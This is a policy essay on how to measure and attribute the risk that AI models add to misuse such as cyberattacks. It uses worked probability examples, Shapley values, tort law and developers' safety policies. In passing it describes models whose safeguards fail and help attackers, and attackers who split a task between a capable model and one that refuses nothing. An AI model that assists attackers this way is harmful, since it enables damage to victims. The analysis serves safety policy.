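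For security, MARIA is therefore most useful for finding cases worth investigating. If a company wanted AI to sort its security alerts, it could have experts examine only the alerts on which the AI and its current staff disagreed. That would be much less work than checking every alert, but it would miss attacks that both had overlooked. MARIA also can't convert the disagreements into expected harm, because that would require knowing how many attacks there are and how much damage they do.

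### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The hope behind MARIA is that a difference can be easier to know than either of the levels it comes from. Whether that is true depends on the kind of error. Suppose there would really be 1,000 attacks without AI and 1,300 with it, but the analyst's figures leave some out:

| Attacks missing from the figures | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
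|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,300 | 300 | 1.30 |
| 200 in each world | 800 | 1,100 | 300 | 1.38 |
| Half in each world | 500 | 650 | 150 | 1.30 |
| Half without AI, a quarter with AI | 500 | 975 | 475 | 1.95 |

Leaving out the same number of attacks in both worlds doesn't affect the difference. Leaving out the same share halves the difference in this example but doesn't change the ratio. If the share differs between the two worlds, perhaps because companies have become better at detecting attacks, both the difference and the ratio are wrong.

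Errors of that last kind can come from how people express uncertainty. In SaferAI's baseline, the most likely number of ransomware gangs was 10, but the wide range raised the average to about 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference and repeats the 10, but gives a narrower range of 6 to 16. The average falls to 10.3, so AI appears to reduce the number of gangs by almost a quarter. SaferAI's researchers think mismatched ranges like this help explain why two of their scenarios showed AI reducing risk.

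A negative control could catch this mistake before publication. The analyst would ask the estimators about an AI that can't do any of the benchmark tasks, then run their answers through the whole model. The estimated added risk should be zero, and any difference from zero would measure the error that the method introduces.

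## Who is charged when several AI models could each have done the harm?

Even a correct estimate of the risk that AI adds as a whole doesn't show how much of it comes from each developer's model. Suppose a criminal group can carry out an attack only with help from an AI model, and any one of three models would do. Each model's safeguards fail 80% of the time, independently of the others. The attack is prevented only if all three models refuse:

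chance of the attack = 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 99.2%

The obvious way to find what one model adds is the but-for test, which means checking whether the harm would have happened without that model. Removing any one of the three models lowers the chance of the attack from 99.2% to 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%. Each model therefore adds 3.2 percentage points, and the three charges add up to 9.6 points, which leaves the other 89.6 points charged to nobody.

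Those 89.6 points are the chance that at least two of the three models would help, in which case the attack would still go ahead if any one of them refused. This is overdetermination, in which each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm by itself. *Higher-Order Responsibility* calls the result a responsibility gap, because a rule has been broken but no single agent is responsible by a counterfactual test.

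 *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) illustrates the gap with two polluting factories.

The gap is this large because each model is so likely to help. If each helped only 1% of the time, the chance of the attack would be 2.97%, and the three charges would add up to 2.94 percentage points. Charges under the but-for test can also add up to more than the total. If the attack needed all three models, and each helped 80% of the time, its chance would be 51.2%. Removing any one model would cut that to zero, so each would be charged the full 51.2 points, and the three charges would add up to 153.6 points.

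*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of AI agents do, treats the gap as a loophole. Someone could spread a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that the but-for effect of each is close to zero. The design therefore adds a figure for the whole group, which compares the harm that would disappear without the group to the harm that would disappear by removing one agent at a time. For the three interchangeable models, such a figure would be:

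(99.2 − 9.6) ÷ 99.2 = 0.90

A value near 1 means that the group made the attack possible but no single member was decisive. It doesn't show how to divide the harm among the members.

### Dividing the total by Shapley value

The Shapley value, which SaferAI used to divide a rise in risk among its factors, can also divide it among developers. Imagine that the three models arrive one after another. The earliest raises the chance of the attack by 80 points, the next by 16 and the last by 3.2. Each model comes earliest in a third of the possible orders, next in a third and last in a third, so its share is:

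(80 + 16 + 3.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 33.1 points

The three shares add up to the full 99.2. Each share is the 33.1% chance that the criminals use that model if they try the models in random order and stop at the first one that helps. If they always start with the most famous chatbot, the chance that they use it is 80%.

A model's share also depends on how dangerous it is. If one of the three helped only 20% of the time, its share would be 8.3 points and the others would have 44.3 each. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports using Shapley values for groups of AI agents partly because an agent's share never falls when its influence grows.

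But a share of 33.1 points doesn't tell a developer what it would achieve by holding its model back. That depends on what the others do:

| Developers who hold back | Chance of the attack | Reduction from the latest one to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | – |
| One | 96% | 3.2 points |
| Two | 80% | 16 points |
| All three | 0% | 80 points |

Suppose the attack would do $100 million of damage. A developer that read its share as a forecast might spend $20 million on a perfect safeguard, believing it would prevent $33.1 million of expected harm. If the other two developers changed nothing, the safeguard would prevent only $3.2 million.

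Charging developers by the but-for test has the opposite problem. If a perfect safeguard costs $5 million, a developer that would pay only $3.2 million for the harm will not buy it. If all three developers decide this way, they leave in place $99.2 million of expected harm that they could have prevented for $15 million. If each had to pay its Shapley share, all three would buy the safeguard. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) likewise finds that Shapley values give the right incentives when the injurers act at the same time.

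The shares also depend on who counts as one participant. If a single company makes two of the three models, its share is 66.1 points when we divide by model and 57.6 when we divide by company, while the other company's share rises from 33.1 to 41.6. Adding competitors also reduces each model's share. With ten such models, each would have about 10 points, although none had become safer.

### When would one more unprotected model add nothing?

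The charge of 3.2 points applies if attackers try all three models. A developer might claim that its charge is zero because a competitor's equally capable model already has weaker safeguards. For misuse, that claim is correct only if all three conditions set out by Williams and colleagues hold: attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

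Suppose there are 100 attackers, each of whom has an 80% chance of success with an unprotected model and none without one. The competitor's model is already unprotected, and now the developer removes its own safeguards:

| Situation | Successes before | Successes after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 attackers have never heard of the competitor's model | 32 | 80 | 48 |
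| 30 attackers can't run the competitor's model | 56 | 80 | 24 |
| Using both models raises the chance of success to 90% | 80 | 90 | 10 |

Professional criminals probably know which models are unprotected, but amateurs may not, especially if nobody has published what the competitor's model can do. A developer that publicly justified weaker safeguards by pointing to that model would also be advertising it.

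Switching between models is probably easy in most cases, according to Williams and colleagues, but moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard. Some attackers will already be using the developer's model and won't need to switch once its safeguards are gone.

Williams and colleagues say that attackers can gain from using both models, and cite 2024 work by Jones and colleagues on models that are more harmful together than alone. For example, an attacker might give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses nothing. If the attack needs both models, the but-for test charges each with the whole attack.

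These conditions matter only where one model can substitute for another. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, it harms its own users, and a competitor's equally bad chatbot doesn't reduce that harm. Overdetermination is rare in such cases, so the but-for test works well.

### How courts handle overdetermination

Lawyers have long argued about two fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so by the but-for test neither caused the loss. Wright and Puppe (2016) report in *Causation* that most people and most courts still treat both fires as causes.

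A popular way to rescue the but-for test is to describe the harm in more detail. The house would not have been destroyed *by two fires* if there had been only one, so each fire counts as necessary. Wright and Puppe object that this trick can turn anything into a cause. If we describe an injury as happening to a person in a hat, the hat counts as necessary too.

Wright's own solution, from *Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985), is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. One fire, together with oxygen, dry fuel and a house, is enough, but the rest of the set is not enough without that fire. The other fire is outside the set, so it doesn't affect the answer. The test also covers causes that are too weak to act alone. If a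 proposal needs two votes and gets three, each vote is a necessary part of a set of two.

If the criminals in the example combined equivalent answers from all three models, each model would be a cause of the attack. If they got what they needed from one model and never asked the others, only that model would be a cause. Wright and Puppe describe a victim who drinks a lethal poison but is beheaded before it takes effect, so only the beheading causes the death.

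The NESS test therefore requires a record of what happened, which nobody has before a model is released. It also doesn't measure each cause's share. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that both the test and the Shapley value give simultaneous injurers the right incentives, but offers reasons to prefer the Shapley value.

Sometimes there is no adequate record even after the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after more than one organisation had wrongly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists couldn't tell which exposure had caused the cancer. The Court of Appeal had applied the but-for test, under which a victim could recover nothing from anyone. The House of Lords allowed the victims' appeals.

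The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) sets out the rule as it later developed. Anyone who wrongly exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos, and so materially increased the risk, is liable for the whole disease, and the victim can claim the full sum from any of them. In that case, the company's asbestos had added only 18% to the amount the victim would have breathed in anyway. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, there was about a 15% chance that the victim would not have developed the disease without the company's asbestos, but the courts still held the company liable.

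An AI case would resemble these if investigators knew that an attacker had used three models but not what each had contributed. But courts would have to extend the asbestos rule to cover it, and that rule is an exception. For illnesses that get worse with each exposure, English courts try to make each defendant pay only for the part it caused. Courts could divide the harm from many small thefts by fraudsters using different models in this way, but not the harm from a single break-in.

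Williams and colleagues give an example closer to the three models. A worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The same argument might fail for an AI developer that defends weak safeguards by pointing to an equally careless competitor. Wright and Puppe explain that a defendant can escape liability if the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway, but only if nobody was legally responsible for the other cause. That cause might be a library book, but probably not a competitor's negligence.

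The same reasoning can apply to very small contributions. In the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), insurers argued that the few local cases of COVID-19 had not caused a national lockdown. The court held that every case in the country by the date of the government's measures was an equal cause of them, even though no single case was necessary or sufficient. Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, thinks American courts abandon the but-for test too readily and may hold people liable for harm that their conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause.

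### Can several developers do wrong if none makes a difference?

The philosopher Derek Parfit first gave an answer that supports neither the Shapley value nor the but-for test on its own. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that what matters is the difference a person's act makes, not a share of the total effect. For each developer, that difference is 3.2 points, not 33.1. But he also argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, replied that there is no easy way to get from the total effect of a set of acts to responsibility for any one of them.

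Parfit soon changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he considers two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Judged by its actual effects, neither act was wrong, because neither made him worse off. But the two men together acted wrongly, because together they could have spared him. Blame depends instead on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as a murderer.

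He also considers what someone should do when others are likely to cause the harm anyway. If holding back requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same, one should hold back, since this can't make things worse and might help. But a sacrifice is pointless if the others carry on. Holding back usually does require a sacrifice from AI developers, because safeguards cost money and drive away customers. Each developer would do better to hold back only if it expected the others to, so an agreement could change what all of them ought to do.

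### The dispute over one more developer

Some critics think AI developers should never excuse their risks by comparing them with their competitors'. They imagine a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Its conduct would not become acceptable if its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless.

The conclusion is right, and the but-for test in fact supports it. If two such laboratories each have a 1% chance of starting a pandemic in a month, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so each adds 0.99 points, almost as much as it would alone. The analogy doesn't settle cases of misuse, in which an attacker can turn to another model if one refuses.

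The critics' objection about coordination is stronger. A developer that counts only the risk its own model adds treats its competitors' behaviour as fixed, but the best course may be for all of them to agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks. In the example with three models, each developer is charged 3.2 points and carries on, though an agreement could remove all 99.2 points.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how much risk an extra developer adds. One critic reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, each should add roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. The critic argued that even a tenth of a risk of human extinction would be unacceptable.

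A reply showed that the added risk could be much smaller. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is 99.2% × 90% = 89.3%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Going from no developers to one adds 72 points.

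The critic accepted the correction, but noted that the original estimate is more accurate when the risks are small. Developers also use similar technology, so their systems may fail together, which reduces the risk each one adds. If the three models in the opening example always helped or refused together, the chance of the attack would be 80%, and removing any one model would not change it. But an extra developer can also intensify the race and lead the others to take more risks, which the calculation with fixed probabilities leaves out.

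### Which measure fits which purpose

To predict the effect of one decision, a developer needs the but-for difference, calculated to account for how others would react. If its competitors would carry on anyway, holding back its model lowers the chance of the attack by 3.2 percentage points. If holding back would lead one of them to do the same, it lowers the chance by 19.2 points.

After an attack, investigators can use the NESS test to decide which models were causes, and courts or insurers can use Shapley values to divide the costs. Neither method estimates what would have happened if one developer had acted differently.

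A joint limit has to apply to the total. Suppose a government wants to keep the chance of the attack below 10%. Three equally dangerous models could each help no more than about 3.5% of the time:

1 − (0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965) ≈ 10%

In that much safer world, removing one model would lower the chance of the attack by 3.2 percentage points, the same drop as when the chance was 99.2%. A regulator that looked only at what each model adds could not tell the two situations apart.

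## Should decisions about release rest on added risk or total risk?

A developer deciding whether to withdraw one of the three interchangeable models needs to know that withdrawing it would lower the chance of an attack by 3.2 percentage points. The people who might be attacked care more about whether that chance is 99.2% or 10%.

### What each measure gets right

The argument for added risk is that a release decision can change only the risk that depends on it. Suppose phishing costs a country $1 billion a year, and its government refuses to approve any AI product while losses exceed $500 million. A model that adds $1 million in losses but saves businesses $50 million would fail this test. A limit on total risk alone can also block tools that would reduce the total. An AI spam filter that cut losses to $900 million would be refused because losses would still exceed the limit.

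Williams and colleagues also say that added risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good evidence about their absolute probability.

The argument for using total risk is that victims bear all of it. A hospital that has to turn patients away after a ransomware attack is no better off if the newest AI model contributed only a twentieth of the risk.

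The harm from an extra attack can also depend on how many attacks there already are. Suppose a country's emergency teams can handle 100 serious break-ins a year, and every break-in beyond that does five times the usual damage because nobody is free to help. A model that leads to 10 more break-ins does five times as much harm if the country already has 100 as it does if the country has 60. Tse and colleagues allow for this in their framework for open models, where the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well society can withstand the harm at the time of release. So an analyst may need to know the total risk to calculate how much a model adds.

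But a high total risk doesn't show which decision would reduce it. Faster software repairs or an agreement among developers might reduce it far more than stopping the next release.

Developers should measure a release's benefits against the same baseline as its risks. A developer may argue that its release adds little risk because attackers could use a competitor's model instead. Most of its customers could use that model too, so the release probably adds little benefit. A developer that counts the whole benefit but only the added risk will find almost any release worthwhile.

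### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic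 had also committed to keeping its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's, but the footnote does not include that commitment.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strict requirements for future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker requirements and will adopt stricter ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also turned some planned measures, such as protecting its models from theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

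The old footnote and the new policy rely on different arguments. The footnote assumed that Anthropic's model would add little risk because a similar one was available. The new policy assumes that if a careful developer stopped, it would lose its ability to do safety research and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The second argument could justify releasing a model that adds considerable risk, as long as falling behind would add more.

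Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, uses both added risk and total risk. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report on the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The company must acknowledge significant risks even if its own contribution is small compared with other developers'.

Suppose Anthropic finds that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high, but wants to go ahead partly because its own systems add relatively little. It must explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with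 no financial stake in the company. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report.

This makes it harder to use a competitor as an excuse, but it doesn't limit total risk. The board and the trust could approve a release even if they agreed total risk was high.

Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
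|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

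None of these requires a delay in a close race against even one careless competitor, and the dispute is mostly about that case. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met that threshold, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has observed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. These commitments may therefore soon matter in practice.

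So far, Anthropic has argued mainly that the risk is low in absolute terms. If the total is low, a developer doesn't need to compare itself with others. Part of Anthropic's case on misaligned AI, in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined another part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

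On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. The pause is a mild test of the argument that restraint by one company makes the world less safe, because a company that only stops releasing models can still train them and use them for research, so it gives up less than one that stops development.

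### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

OpenAI added a rule about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only under these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- The adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
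- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The second condition is a test of added risk. If that test always worked, the last condition wouldn't be needed. OpenAI includes it to avoid a race to the bottom, in which companies keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other.

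Google DeepMind stated in February 2025 that whether it adopted some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025, but continued to argue that certain safeguards do much less for society unless the whole industry applies them. It also kept the option of protecting a model less strongly against theft if the model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, it still considers other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

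Comparing a model with others already available makes most sense when the risk is theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing Google's. The argument is weaker for safeguards against misuse, because many attackers will use whichever chatbot they already know.

No developer is publicly known to have used one of these rules to lower an existing safeguard. If OpenAI did so, the public would know, because the company must announce any adjustment. But a developer could decide never to build an expensive safeguard because its competitors lack one, and outsiders might not notice.

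### Does the least careful developer set the standard?

Williams and colleagues argue that rules like these let the least responsible company set the baseline for everyone. For example, three developers might have safeguards that block 95% of dangerous requests when a newcomer enters the market with safeguards that block 80%. The three relax theirs to 81%. The newcomer then drops to 70% to win back customers who dislike refusals, and the three follow to 71%. They have been stricter than the newcomer throughout, but they now let through 29% of dangerous requests instead of 5%.

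OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if the company can judge the effect of each change, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Developers find it hard to assess even their own models. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still determining whether the model had crossed one of its thresholds. Competitors' safeguards are also hard to judge, because they may be secret and because two different techniques can work equally well. Mistakes are likely to lead to weaker safeguards, because a company under commercial pressure has reasons to overrate its own precautions and underrate those of others.

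They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A developer that weakens a safeguard may also face greater legal liability, because adopting the safeguard showed that it had foreseen the danger.

Anthropic's answer is that holding back alone could make things worse. Whether it would depends on several effects that nobody has measured. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 10%, and one careful developer's models account for 1 point that would disappear if it stopped:

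| What else happens if the developer stops | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Others lose its safety research and example, which adds 2 points | 11% |
| The same, but the race also slows, which removes 2 points | 9% |

Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of these effects. The argument is also convenient for a company that earns money by continuing, and any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest could make it. But restraint can also benefit a company. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and prepare a company for later regulation.

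Williams and Freund accept that there is a collective action problem. They were at first mostly critical of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, because a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptably high and releasing the model anyway would have less effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

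They ended up more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If Anthropic had kept both the promise and the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think it is better to be honest about the constraint, but they also think a company that believes only collective action will work should do more to get stronger regulation.

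Anthropic and its critics agree that one developer can't control total risk. Anthropic concludes that it shouldn't bind itself unconditionally, and its critics reply that conditional promises make it harder for any developer to stick to its limits. A binding rule for all developers would address both concerns.

### What laws and codes require

The laws so far mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks, and none of those described here sets a numerical limit on the total risk society will accept.

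California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law can cover a model even if attackers had an equally capable alternative, because a model can materially contribute to harm that would have happened without it.

The law sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a library book that contains the same information, but not a competitor's chatbot. This baseline is close to the one Google DeepMind uses for its misuse thresholds, which is fixed and assumes no generative AI.

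New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

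The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, explicitly allows one comparison with other models. Commitment 6, which covers protecting models from theft and tampering, exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether developers may make similar comparisons when choosing safeguards against other dangers.

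An assessment of added risk can inform policy without settling whether to restrict open weights. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president, assessed the risks that open weights add relative to closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

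### How nuclear and transport rules limit risk

American nuclear regulators have long used both measures together. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised in 2018, covers changes to an existing power plant, such as less frequent testing of a pump. The plant's owner calculates how much the change would increase the yearly chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged:

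| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Normally acceptable, unless the plant's total seems to be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally not acceptable |

The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter. A change that lowers the risk passes this part of the review, but the owner must also preserve backup protections and safety margins.

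Suppose a plant's total risk is 80 in a million, and its owner proposes a series of changes that each add 5 in a million. Three changes would bring the total to 95 in a million. The fourth would bring it to 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, so the owner would have to make the plant safer elsewhere first. Very small changes could still add up, since 30 changes of 0.9 in a million add 27 in a million. The guide therefore calls for owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes.

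The owner of a nuclear plant controls everything that contributes to the plant's total risk, but an AI developer controls only part of the risk of an AI-assisted attack, which also depends on other companies, attackers and defenders. Nuclear engineers, unlike AI developers, can estimate the total risk from decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail.

GAMAB, the European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing one, is simpler to apply than a limit on total risk because nobody has to agree on an acceptable total. But applying it means assuming that the existing level of risk is tolerable. It also works best when the new system replaces the old one. If a railway replaces a signalling system with one that is equally safe, the expected number of accidents stays the same, but if it opens a second line as safe and as busy as the first, the number doubles.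 New AI models often add to those already in use, so the total risk could rise even if each model were as safe as the last.

### What a double limit would do for AI

A double limit would restrict both the risk each release adds and the total risk after it. In the earlier example, ten releases each added 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and together raised it from 1% to 2.5%. Each passed a limit of 0.2 points on added risk. If the total were also limited to 1.6%, the first four would pass and the fifth would fail.

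This table applies the same limits to other cases. Like the nuclear guide, the double limit makes an exception for releases that reduce risk:

| Total before | Change from the release | Total after | Limit on added risk only | Limit on total risk only | Double limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.15 points | 1.15% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1% | +0.5 points | 1.5% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 1.55% | +0.15 points | 1.7% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
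| 2% | −0.1 points | 1.9% | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The double limit would also give developers a reason to pay for better defences. If total risk had reached 1.6%, a company that helped cut it by 0.3 percentage points would allow two more releases like those in the example.

Someone would have to decide who gets the room left under the limit. On a first-come basis, one company could use all of it with four quick releases, and a more careful competitor would have to wait. Companies might therefore hurry to release, which is the opposite of what the limit is for. A regulator could divide the room in advance or sell it, but would need to know how much risk each model adds.

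A limit on total risk could also block AI models because of risk that AI didn't cause. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 1.7%, every model that added any risk would fail, though AI had caused none of the rise. The regulator could instead limit the combined risk that all AI models add to a fixed baseline without AI. This would stop the drift over the ten releases without counting the equipment's effect against AI. But risk from other sources could still grow, so a government would still need to watch the total.

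Open models complicate this further, because a developer can't withdraw one if the total risk later proves too high. The risk it adds will fall only if defences improve. Tse and colleagues also want developers to assess an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after removing its safeguards, so it might count as adding more risk than a closed model with the same abilities.

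The hardest problem with limiting total risk is measuring it. If experts put the yearly chance of an attack anywhere between 0.5% and 5%, nobody can tell whether it already exceeds a limit of 1.6%. For cybercrime, where some data on losses exist, a regulator could check whether estimated losses were rising quickly and demand stronger evidence before the next release. For biological weapons, a numerical limit on total risk would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

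A rougher version is possible without exact numbers. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a developer suspends release if a model crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome such as certain biological threats. Below that line, the developer compares the model with existing ones to decide how much testing it needs. An open model that surpasses the best closed ones gets the most intensive evaluation, and one well behind them gets a lighter check. Developers also periodically review whether small increases together justify changing the threshold.

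This resembles a double limit, but each developer still applies it to its own models. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, and that countries align their rules. Without such third parties, a developer can limit the risk its own model adds and report the total risk honestly, but it can't promise to keep the total below a given level.
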